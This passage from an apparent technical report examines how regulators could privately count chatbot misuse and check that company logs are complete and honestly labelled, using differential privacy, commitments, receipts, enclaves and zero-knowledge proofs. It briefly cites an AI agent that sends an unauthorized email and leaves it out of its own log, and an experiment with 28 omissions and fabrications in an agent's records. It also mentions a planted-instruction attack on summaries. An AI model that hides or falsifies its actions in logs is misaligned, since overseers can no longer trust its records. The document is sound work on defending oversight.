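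For a given epsilon, the least noise is needed when a single trusted party adds it. Google's Recorder system gives this role to an enclave, so anyone who breaks into the enclave can see the counts before the noise is added.

| Who adds the noise | Standard deviation for a million conversations at epsilon 0.1 | What privacy depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Each client, to its own label | 10,000 | The client's own software |
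| Two servers, each in full | 20 | At least one honest server |
| Two servers, jointly in a multiparty computation | 14 | At least one honest server |
| The log holder or an enclave | 14 | The log holder's honesty or the enclave's security |

### Urania: summaries written from keywords alone

Urania applies these methods to the kind of summaries that Anthropic Insights produces. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the system works in four steps:

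1. **Private clustering.** As in Anthropic's tool, models turn each conversation into a short summary and then into a list of numbers. A differentially private algorithm finds the centers of the clusters. The system then assigns each conversation to the nearest center but keeps the assignments secret.
2. **Noisy sizes.** The system adds noise to each cluster's size and drops the cluster if the result is too small.
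3. **Keywords.** A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200. The system counts them, adds noise and keeps the most frequent ones.
4. **Summaries.** A language model writes a title and a description from those keywords. It never sees the conversations.

The last step does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because any calculation that uses only differentially private results has the same guarantee as those results (a rule called *post-processing*). This limits attacks like the one by Annamalai and colleagues, because a planted instruction can affect the summary only through the noisy clusters and keyword counts.

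Liu and colleagues compared Urania with their simplified copy of Anthropic's tool, because Anthropic had not released the code. They ran both on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the copy's topics also appeared in Urania's summaries. A language model also judged which of the two summaries described a conversation better. The table gives the total of the epsilons for clustering, cluster sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list.

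| Setting, as Liu and colleagues name it | Total epsilon | Topics also found by Urania | Judge preferred Urania |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | 90.7% | Not tested |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72.3% | 62% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46.1% | 65% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27.1% | 69% |
| High privacy | 5 | 7.8% | 64% |

The decline comes mainly from the clustering. With more noise, the algorithm finds fewer usable centers and places many of them far from any conversation. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the "high privacy" setting is weak compared with the regulator's count, because an epsilon of 5 would let an observer raise a 50% suspicion to 99.3%.

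The judge's preference for Urania, which reached 70% with a different keyword list, is hard to interpret. When a model scored each summary on its own from 1 to 5, both systems averaged less than 1.4. Some of Urania's summaries were also clearly wrong. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the copy of Anthropic's tool summarized the conversation as "Russian Language Support and Communication," while Urania summarized it as "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology." Liu and colleagues suspect that people would notice this loss of detail more than the model did.

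The researchers also tested whether the summaries revealed that a particular conversation was in the data. They created 99 harmless conversations and one sensitive medical one, then ran each system 200 times, including the medical conversation in half of the runs. An attacker tried to identify which runs included the medical conversation by how closely any summary resembled it. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means always being right, the attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the copy.

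Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, call this evidence of "significantly stronger protection." The experiment is too small to support that. With 100 runs of each kind, chance alone typically moves such a score by about 0.04, so the two results may not differ. Urania also used an epsilon of 21 in this test, which is so high that the formal limit is almost meaningless. The attack was also simple, and a better one might have succeeded against either system.

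### Better answers from fixed questions

Google researchers published two alternatives to Urania in October 2026. One, *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), drops the clustering step. It adds noise to keyword counts, keeps the keywords that pass a threshold, and asks a language model to propose topics based on them. It then sorts the conversations into those topics. With a small epsilon, fewer keywords pass and the topics become broader. If none pass, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge, so a plausible topic may not be one that users discussed. On more than a million short requests, the language model cost about $175, compared with $40 for Urania.

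Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, begin with the analyst's questions. Their system works out which categories the questions require and produces an artificial table with roughly the same statistics as the real conversations. Chen and colleagues then had a language model answer factual questions about WildChat using only each system's output:

| System | Correct at epsilon 1 | Correct at epsilon 10 |
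|---|---|---|
| Urania | 6% | 7% |
| One flat set of categories found in the data | 45.3% | 45.3% |
| SHIP | 63% | 58.7% |

A higher epsilon barely helped Urania, which suggests that its summaries lack the requested details however much noise is added. The comparison favors SHIP, because Chen and colleagues designed it for such questions and used a similar system of categories to determine the correct answers. SHIP did slightly worse with less noise, so small differences in the table probably mean little.

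Another drawback of Urania for a regulator is that its clusters change from one analysis to the next. A cluster about medication in 2026 may have no equivalent in 2027. Razeghi therefore fixes the list of concepts before processing any private records. Each record can contribute to up to three concepts, with a total weight of at most 1. The system adds noise to the totals, keeps the ten largest and uses a language model to describe them. An automatic check rejects descriptions that mention other concepts or reverse a comparison, because these errors would mislead readers even though they would not harm privacy.

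Razeghi tested this on consumer complaints and on Amazon and Yelp reviews, not on chatbot logs. With noise added directly to the totals, the ten published concepts kept most of the weight of the true top ten. The written summaries were not clearly better than those from a simpler method based on a noisy keyword count. On the complaints, a language model rated their accuracy 4.67 out of 5 and that of the keyword-based summaries 5, but it rated only three summaries of each kind.

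Publishing the ten largest totals is also the wrong choice for rare harms. Razeghi inserted artificial records about an extra concept and found that the concept seldom reached the published list unless there were many such records. A regulator that wants to learn about attempts to build weapons should specifically request the count of those attempts, however small it may be.

### Two million conversations about images

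In November 2026 Google used Urania to study its own users. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2.1 million conversations in which people had asked Google's Gemini chatbot to create or edit images. The system sorted the conversations into about 800 clusters and answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether the user wanted to change the lighting. No researcher looked at an image or read a prompt.

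The published statistics together have an epsilon of at most 0.04 for one conversation. By itself, that would raise a 50% suspicion to no more than 51%. With the Laplace mechanism alone, splitting 0.04 over the 21 questions would give each count a standard deviation of about 740. That much noise would have overwhelmed the counts for many clusters, since the study included any cluster with at least 50 conversations.

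Random sampling makes such a small epsilon possible. An observer usually doesn't know whether a particular conversation was in the sample at all. If each conversation has a probability $q$ of being included and the analysis of the sample has an epsilon of $\varepsilon$, the epsilon for the whole procedure is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \ln\bigl(1 + q\,(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\bigr).$$

With a 1% sample, for example, an analysis with an epsilon of 1.6 has a total epsilon of about 0.04. The extra protection from sampling disappears for anyone whose conversation is known to be in the sample. The guarantee also covers only one conversation, so a user with 50 conversations could have an epsilon of up to 2.

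The study found that almost 80% of the conversations about social media images involved people. It also compared the length and vocabulary of prompts in different categories, but the noise made it "impossible to make precise comparative statements". Tucker-Ray and colleagues interpret their results as showing directions and, to some extent, rankings. Some rankings are very close. Users asked for precise positioning of objects in 28.2% of conversations in Germany and 28.1% in the United States, a difference that may well come from noise or sampling.

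The analysis had two other limits, largely unrelated to noise. Nobody could check the labels by reading conversations, and because each conversation was treated separately, the analysis could not show whether users came back or learned to write better prompts.

### How rare a misuse can be and still show up

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a certain misuse happens at all, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the misuse. With one conversation as the privacy unit and an epsilon of 0.1, the noise exceeds 23 about 5% of the time, so the regulator raises the alarm only if the published count is above 23. For the count to exceed 23 in 95% of the possible outcomes, the logs must contain about 50 real cases. Without noise, three expected cases would be enough to give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

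To detect a doubling from one year to the next, the regulator needs about 80 cases in the first year, because both totals contain added noise and the number of cases also varies by chance. Without the added noise, it would need about 27.

The table converts these figures into the number of conversations needed, given per year for a doubling. The last two columns assume protection for a whole user, who may contribute up to 50 conversations, and this requires about 2,300 and 3,300 cases.

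| True rate | Detect it (one conversation protected) | Detect a doubling (one conversation protected) | Detect it (whole user protected) | Detect a doubling (whole user protected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 | 80,000 | 2.3 million | 3.3 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500,000 | 800,000 | 23 million | 33 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 million | 8 million | 230 million | 330 million |
| 1 in a million | 50 million | 80 million | 2.3 billion | 3.3 billion |

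The three deployers' million conversations are therefore enough to detect a doubling of a misuse that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, but not of one that occurs once in 100,000. Noise matters more when the results are broken down into smaller counts. Their 1,200 conversations with signs of suicidal intent average 24 for each of 50 states, so noise with a standard deviation of 14 would hide most differences between states. A company with hundreds of millions of users has much larger counts, so privacy noise is rarely a good reason to withhold its national totals.

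A higher epsilon makes detection easier. At an epsilon of 1 for each conversation, about seven cases are enough to detect a misuse and 28 to detect a doubling, nearly as good as with no noise. But an observer who was 50% sure about one conversation could become 73% sure. The regulator might accept that risk for a yearly count of scam attempts but not for a count of suicidal users.

These calculations assume that every label is correct. With the classifier from the earlier example, false alarms would usually distort the count of a rare type of misuse far more than the noise does.

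### Groups and other people's conversations

Differential privacy limits what a result reveals because one record is in the data, but not what people can conclude about a group. If a regulator reported that users of one language often asked about illegal drugs, employers or the police might treat every speaker of that language with suspicion. Noise would not prevent this harm, even to a speaker who had never used a chatbot, because the finding does not depend on any one conversation. The regulator has to decide separately which groups to report on.

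The guarantee also weakens when several people write about the same person. Suppose the woman who had a miscarriage confides in 20 relatives and friends, and each of them asks a chatbot how to comfort her. If epsilon is 0.1 for each conversation, it can be as high as 2 for all 20 together. An observer who already knew who these people were could then raise a 50% suspicion to 88%.

Noisy thresholds have the same weakness, since a secret like the confidential project name still passes once enough people mention it.

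*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that differential privacy fits language poorly for a related reason. Protecting a whole conversation can require so much noise that the result is useless, while protecting single words rarely hides the secret, because the rest of the text reveals it. The first problem mainly affects systems that alter or release text. In a count, noise with a standard deviation of only 14 can protect a whole conversation. The second problem also affects counts, since removing the sister's name from her brother's question would not stop a classifier from labeling it as a question about a miscarriage.

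## Checking that the totals are true

Secure aggregation and differential privacy hide individual records, so they also hide records that somebody has left out or made up. Before a regulator can believe a published total, at least five separate claims have to be true:

| Claim | Example of a violation | What can support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The servers added correctly | Server 1 announces 269 instead of 769 | Commitments that anyone can add up |
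| Each input had the permitted form | One conversation counts as 50 | Validity proofs |
| The log contains every conversation and no invented ones | A company drops conversations about suicide | A second record that the company does not write |
| The agreed classifier produced the labels | A company asks a narrower question | Zero-knowledge proofs or attestation |
| The noise was random | A company picks −30 | Joint coin flips or attestation |

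Validity proofs establish the second claim. The third is the hardest to establish. A certified meter largely does so for electricity, but a chatbot company writes its own log.

### Adding up the commitments

Prio's servers can announce a false sum without anyone noticing. The commitments that Kursawe and colleagues wanted meters to sign can make such a sum detectable, because multiplying commitments adds the numbers inside them. Each company publishes a commitment $g^{c}h^{r}$ to its count $c$, where $r$ is a random number, and splits both $c$ and $r$ between the servers. The servers announce the totals of the counts and of the random numbers, which anyone can check against the product of the commitments.

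Suppose three companies have counts of 4, 7 and 5 and random numbers of 6, 2 and 9. If $g$ is 2, $h$ is 3 and we keep only remainders after division by 47, their commitments are 8, 24 and 9, and the product of the commitments is 36. The servers announce a total count of 16 and a random-number total of 17, which match the commitments because $2^{16} \cdot 3^{17}$ also gives 36. If a server lowered the total count to 15, the result would be 18 and the check would fail. Real systems use much larger numbers. The check works only if nobody knows which power of $g$ equals $h$, because a server that knew could change both totals so that they still matched the commitments.

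### Why a signed log can be incomplete

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that being able to detect any later change to a log is not enough to show that the log is complete. In one scenario, an AI agent sends two emails, both with permission, and logs them. In another, it also sends a third email without permission and leaves it out of the log. The log is the same in both scenarios, with valid signatures, so nobody who reads only the log can tell which one happened. Nor can they tell from the log alone whether a chatbot company left out a conversation.

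Zhao cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications in an agent's records. A log kept outside the agent's own software revealed all 28, while a tamper-evident log kept by that software revealed none. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder that aims to add less than a millisecond per event, acknowledges this limit by explicitly excluding completeness from its goals.

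*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes recording every request before the safety check begins. Each request must later have exactly one outcome: a refusal, an answer or an error. If a log contains 1,000 requests, 60 refusals, 930 answers and 5 errors, five requests have no recorded outcome. But the totals still match if a company removes a request together with its outcome, and Kamimura acknowledges that the check cannot detect requests that were never logged. The proposal has no known external implementations.

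To check that the log is complete, an auditor needs a second record that the company doesn't control. The auditor looks for that record's entries in the log to find omissions, and also checks the log's entries against the record to find any that were invented. One confirmed omission proves that the log is incomplete, but even if every entry matches, something could be missing from both records.

### Commitments and receipts

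Users can provide the second record if the company gives them receipts. The company first commits to a whole day's conversations with one short value. It hashes each conversation together with a secret random number, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single value is left. The hashes form a *Merkle tree*, and the final value is its *root*. Changing any conversation changes the root. To show that a conversation is in the tree, the company only has to supply the neighboring hash at each level. For a million conversations, that takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

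Many people type the same short messages, so without the random number anyone could hash a guess such as "I want to die" and look for a match. Kamimura's draft hashes the prompt alone and lists this kind of guessing as a risk.

Receipts work in four steps:

1. When a conversation ends, the company sends the user's device a signed receipt with the conversation's hash.
2. That night, the company publishes the root and the number of conversations in the tree.
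3. The device later asks for the neighboring hashes and checks that they lead to the published root.
4. If the company can't supply them, the signed receipt is evidence that it left the conversation out.

The root has to appear somewhere public, or the company could show one root to users and another to the regulator. The web already has a similar system, *Certificate Transparency*, which records website certificates in public Merkle trees. According to *Right to History* (2026), it protects billions of certificates.

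*VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for chatbot conversations, built mainly so that the conversations could serve as evidence in court. It combines all of a user's conversations into one root, which both the user's device and the company sign. The devices also compare roots, so if the company has shown them different histories, they hold two signed roots that contradict each other. With realistic texts of about 21 KB per exchange, an update took about 9 milliseconds, so a million updates would take about two and a half hours of computing. The extra data added 0.9% to storage.

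VCT covers one account at a time, so a regulator would also need a root for the whole company and the number of accounts that root includes. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes another prototype, which issues a lasting receipt for each policy decision by an AI system. That prototype has no public witnesses who could detect conflicting versions of the log.

### How many receipts it takes

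If a share $m$ of all conversations is missing from the log, the probability that $n$ randomly chosen receipts include at least one missing conversation is

$$P = 1 - (1-m)^n.$$

Suppose a million conversations include 1,000 that the classifier flags for suicidal intent, or 0.1%.

| What the company leaves out | Flagged share in the remaining log | Chance that 300 receipts reveal it | Receipts needed for 95% |
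|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of all conversations, at random | 0.1% | 95% | About 300 |
| Half of the flagged conversations | 0.05% | 14% | About 6,000 |
| 90% of the flagged conversations | 0.01% | 24% | About 3,300 |

Checking receipts can catch an omission that doesn't affect the statistic and miss one that badly distorts it. If a company loses 1% of its conversations in a server failure, a check of 300 receipts will probably expose the loss, even though the reported rate is still right. The same check will probably miss a company hiding 900 flagged conversations, which cuts its rate by 90%.

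Checking 3,300 receipts is practical if software does it automatically. Checking a random 1% of the receipts in the example, or 10,000, would almost certainly catch at least one of the 900 omissions. The sample has to be random because users in a crisis may be less likely to check, and their conversations are the ones a company would want to hide. A company could also program its own app to skip flagged conversations, so a browser extension or the phone's operating system would be a more independent checker.

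The company can also withhold the receipt, since a small classifier can flag a conversation within milliseconds. A device therefore has to treat a missing receipt as a warning. But this is weaker evidence than a broken promise to include a conversation, because a lost connection could also cause a missing receipt.

### Test accounts that trigger the label

Checking random receipts is inefficient because 999 out of 1,000 come from conversations that the company has no reason to hide. A regulator can instead open test accounts and write messages that should trigger the label. If the classifier flags 90% of these test conversations and the company hides 90% of what it flags, each one has an 81% chance of going missing. Two test conversations are enough to detect the omissions with 96% probability, while random checking needs 3,300 receipts to reach 95%. If the company hides only half of the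 flagged conversations, the regulator needs five test conversations to reach 95%.

These numbers assume that the company can't recognize the test accounts. A new account whose first message is about suicide stands out. So do accounts that share a payment card, a network address or a style of writing, or that request an inclusion proof after every conversation. A company that recognized a test account would leave that account's conversations in the log.

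Tests can still work if the company fails to recognize some of the test accounts. Suppose it recognizes 95% of them and hides 90% of flagged conversations from all other accounts. About 73 test conversations would then give a 95% chance of detection. The regulator could improve the odds by recruiting people with old accounts and asking them to chat normally for weeks before testing. It would also have to subtract the test conversations from the total, since 73 of them could add about 7% to a count of 1,000.

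Testers also need legal protection, because a company could close their accounts as fraudulent. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) recommend a legal safe harbor that would protect auditors from account suspensions and lawsuits.

### Comparing the log with a bill

Bills could serve the same purpose as a feeder meter. Developers often charge deployers by the token, so the developer's invoice records usage independently of the deployer's log. Suppose company C's 750,000 conversations average 1,500 tokens each, or 1.125 billion in total. If C deletes 10% of its log, the invoice will show over 100 million more tokens than the log.

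Selective omissions are much harder to detect. If C hides 90% of its 925 labeled conversations, about 1.25 million tokens are missing, or 0.11% of the total. Repeated requests, failed requests and hidden instructions to the model can easily cause a larger difference. C could also replace each hidden conversation with an invented harmless one of the same length, and the invoice would still match.

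A list of requests would be more useful than a total. The developer could record a random identifier for every request it receives, and C's log would have to contain all of them. Comparing the two would reveal even a single missing conversation without anyone reading its text. The developer's list would serve the same purpose as the independent mail server in Zhao's example, which records every email that an agent sends outside the firm. This check works only if all of C's traffic goes through the developer, and C could still send sensitive conversations to an open-weight model on its own servers.

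For developer-held logs, nobody outside the company has such a list. A subscriber typically pays the same monthly fee for ten messages as for a thousand, and the developer itself issues the bill. Both forms of reconciliation appear to be only ideas so far, without a published test on chatbot logs.

### Opening a random sample to an auditor

Users can't detect invented conversations by checking their receipts, because no user holds receipts for those conversations. Suppose a company with 1,200 labeled conversations out of a million adds a million harmless ones that never took place. Its reported rate falls from 0.12% to 0.06%, and every real user's receipt is still valid.

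A trusted auditor could detect fake or mislabeled conversations by reading a small random sample. The company must first publish the root of its commitment tree. The regulator then uses a public lottery to pick positions in the tree, so the company can't prepare those records in advance. The auditor checks that the text of each record matches its commitment, that the label is right and that a real person wrote it. If the auditor reads 300 of a million conversations, each has only a 0.03% chance of being read.

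When half the log is invented, a sample of five contains at least one invented conversation with 97% probability. That conversation is hard to recognize, since a language model can write convincing small talk. The auditor therefore needs evidence from outside the text, such as a payment or the user's confirmation, which exposes more about the people in the sample.

A company might also avoid opening a conversation by claiming that the user deleted it. VCT makes this harder because the user's device has to sign the account's new root after a deletion. Without that signature, the auditor can treat the missing conversation as a failed check.

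Financial auditors routinely sample records in this way, but no trial with committed chatbot logs appears to have been published. An auditor who reads 300 conversations still needs oversight, but could do much less harm than one who reads every conversation.

### Logging inside an enclave

An enclave could hold the only key that can decrypt users' messages, and add each conversation to the log before releasing the chatbot's answer. The company would then be unable to answer a message through this service without recording it. Before sending anything, the user's device would check the enclave's attestation, as phones do in Google's Recorder system.

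The computing overhead can be low. *Right to History* cites an older design for general computer systems that stores an append-only log in trusted hardware and adds about 4% overhead. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues put the slowdown from a GPU enclave at less than 5%.

The weak point is traffic that never reaches the enclave. A company could run a second copy of the chatbot on ordinary servers and send some users there. To prevent this, users' apps would have to refuse to connect to those servers, but the company usually writes the apps. Kamimura notes that attestation alone does not prove that every request was logged. Someone who can forge attestations, as in the attacks described earlier, could also bypass the logging program. Using this method to ensure that chatbot logs are complete is still only a proposal.

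### Proving which classifier ran

A complete log can still give a false count if the labels are wrong. A company that fears receipts would reveal a deleted conversation has a reason to relabel it as harmless instead.

A zero-knowledge proof can rule out labels that the agreed classifier did not produce. The company commits to the classifier's parameters, then proves for each conversation that this model produced the recorded label from the stored text. The proof can also fix the wording of the question, which is part of the model's input. The access policy in Google's system does not fix that wording.

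Such proofs used to be far too slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured zkLLM, a faster system from 2024. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports results for Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve. The last column of the table shows the time for one text multiplied by a million.

| System | Model size | Text length | Time per text on one GPU | One million texts |
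|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | 48 seconds | 1.5 years |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 93 seconds | 2.9 years |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 1,024 tokens | 9 seconds | 107 days |

These results come from different GPUs, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Running times also vary widely between systems. In the tests for *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, DeepProve took 270 seconds to process 64 tokens with a model of only 270 million parameters.

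FlashProve suits labeling particularly well because, by default, each proof checks only the token that follows the text, and a yes-or-no label needs only one token. Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents, or $64,000 for a million conversations. The earlier estimate for labeling in a multiparty computation was $1.4 million, even with a model about 300 times smaller and texts an eighth as long. Proofs are cheaper because the log holder already has the text and can do all the work on one machine, without moving data or keys between servers.

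If the company has committed to all its labels, a regulator can check them by picking 3,300 conversations at random and requesting proofs only for those. If the company relabeled 90% of its flagged conversations as harmless, the check would detect this with 95% probability. At Sable's price, the proofs would cost about $210.

Existing systems would need changes before they could do this. Sable proves what a model produced from a prompt that the verifier can see, but the regulator must not see the conversation, so the proof would also have to show that the hidden text matches its commitment in the log. This extra step may add little time. Solberg's component for proving hash calculations takes 2.8 millionths of a second per step, so a 21 KB conversation would take around a millisecond. The larger obstacle is that Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so they reveal some information about the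 computation. Solberg intends the current version for open-weight models and for verifiers such as auditors. FlashProve, by contrast, hides the model's parameters.

Both systems also run their proofs on an integer version of the model, because ordinary rounding can vary between machines. On a standard text collection, Sable's integer version chose the same next token as the original model 86.3% of the time. The regulator and the company should therefore agree on the integer version as the classifier and measure its error rates, because the original model's error rates may differ enough to distort a count of rare events.

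Checks that need less computation give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a 7-billion-parameter model's whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals a randomly selected part of it. A full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds in the same comparison. But the revealed part contains some of the model's parameters and intermediate values, which could expose information about a private conversation.

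*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also proves only a random sample of the computation, but hides its contents. A proof for a model with 600 million parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU. With the default settings, a provider can skip almost half of the computation and still pass. The method is meant to catch providers who run a cheaper model, which usually changes most of the computation. But a company that wants to change one label from 1 to 0 may need to alter very little of it. Lowering the share a provider can skip from 50% to 10% requires about 6.6 times as many samples, and the work grows roughly in proportion.

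### Proving the query and the noise

Once the company has committed to correct labels, multiplying the commitments is enough to check a simple count. A count for one state or language also requires a proof that the company selected the right records. *PAC to the Future* (2026) describes VerDP, an earlier research framework that uses zero-knowledge proofs to check differentially private queries on private data.

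The noise needs its own check, because a company that draws it alone can pick a convenient number. At an epsilon of 0.1 for one conversation, the company could subtract 30 from its count without raising much suspicion. Stronger privacy would let it subtract more. If the guarantee covers a user with up to 50 conversations, it could subtract about 1,500, which is more than the three deployers' combined count of 1,200.

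Coin flips that neither side controls can replace the company's choice:

1. The company commits to 800 hidden bits and proves that each is 0 or 1.
2. The regulator announces 800 random bits of its own.
3. Wherever the regulator's bit is 1, the company's hidden bit changes to its opposite.
4. The noise is the number of 1s among the resulting bits, minus 400.

The result is random if either side chose its bits at random. The regulator never learns the noise, because it sees only commitments. It can still multiply these commitments with those to the labels and check that the published figure is the true count plus the noise. With 800 flips, the noise has a standard deviation of 14, the same as in the Laplace example. But this method gives only the weaker form of differential privacy, with a $\delta$. Keeping epsilon at 0.1 with a very small $\delta$ would require thousands of flips and more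 noise.

According to *VDDP* (2025), Biswas and Cormode proposed a verifiable method for noise of this kind in 2023. *VDDP* develops more efficient protocols for other types of noise. Google's Recorder system, which Cheu and colleagues describe, instead relies on attestation, so the company can't choose the noise unless it breaks the enclave.

### What the OpenMined pilots tested

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, organized two pilots that show how a company and an outside body can run a joint computation. One, in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), was meant to test a private model with private questions. Anthropic would not see the questions, and the institute would not see the model's parameters. After both sides approved the program, an enclave with an NVIDIA H100 GPU ran it. The pilot used public stand-ins: GPT-2, a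 small model from 2019, and five rows from a collection of biology questions.

Trask and colleagues report that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Most of that time went into preparing the program and agreeing to run it, while transferring the data, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants found the technical detail burdensome and wanted a simple sign that a result was trustworthy, like the lock icon in a web browser. The pilot shows that a company and a government body can agree on a computation and enforce the agreement. It provides no evidence about complete conversation logs, because it tested a model and involved no logs.

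The other pilot did use real usage data. In 2023, outside researchers studied whether the recommendation algorithm of Dailymotion, a French video platform, favored sexually suggestive videos. Beers and Toner describe how Dailymotion uploaded its data to a secure server and gave the researchers invented data for developing their program. After reviewing the program, the company ran it on the real data. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. But Dailymotion supplied the data itself, and the setup gave the researchers no way to check whether any was missing.

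Beers and Toner say future versions could protect against companies that delete a model's logs or replace the audited model with another. They note that in OpenMined's deployments so far, the company could reject any question, and suggest that legislation could require companies to take part in important research.
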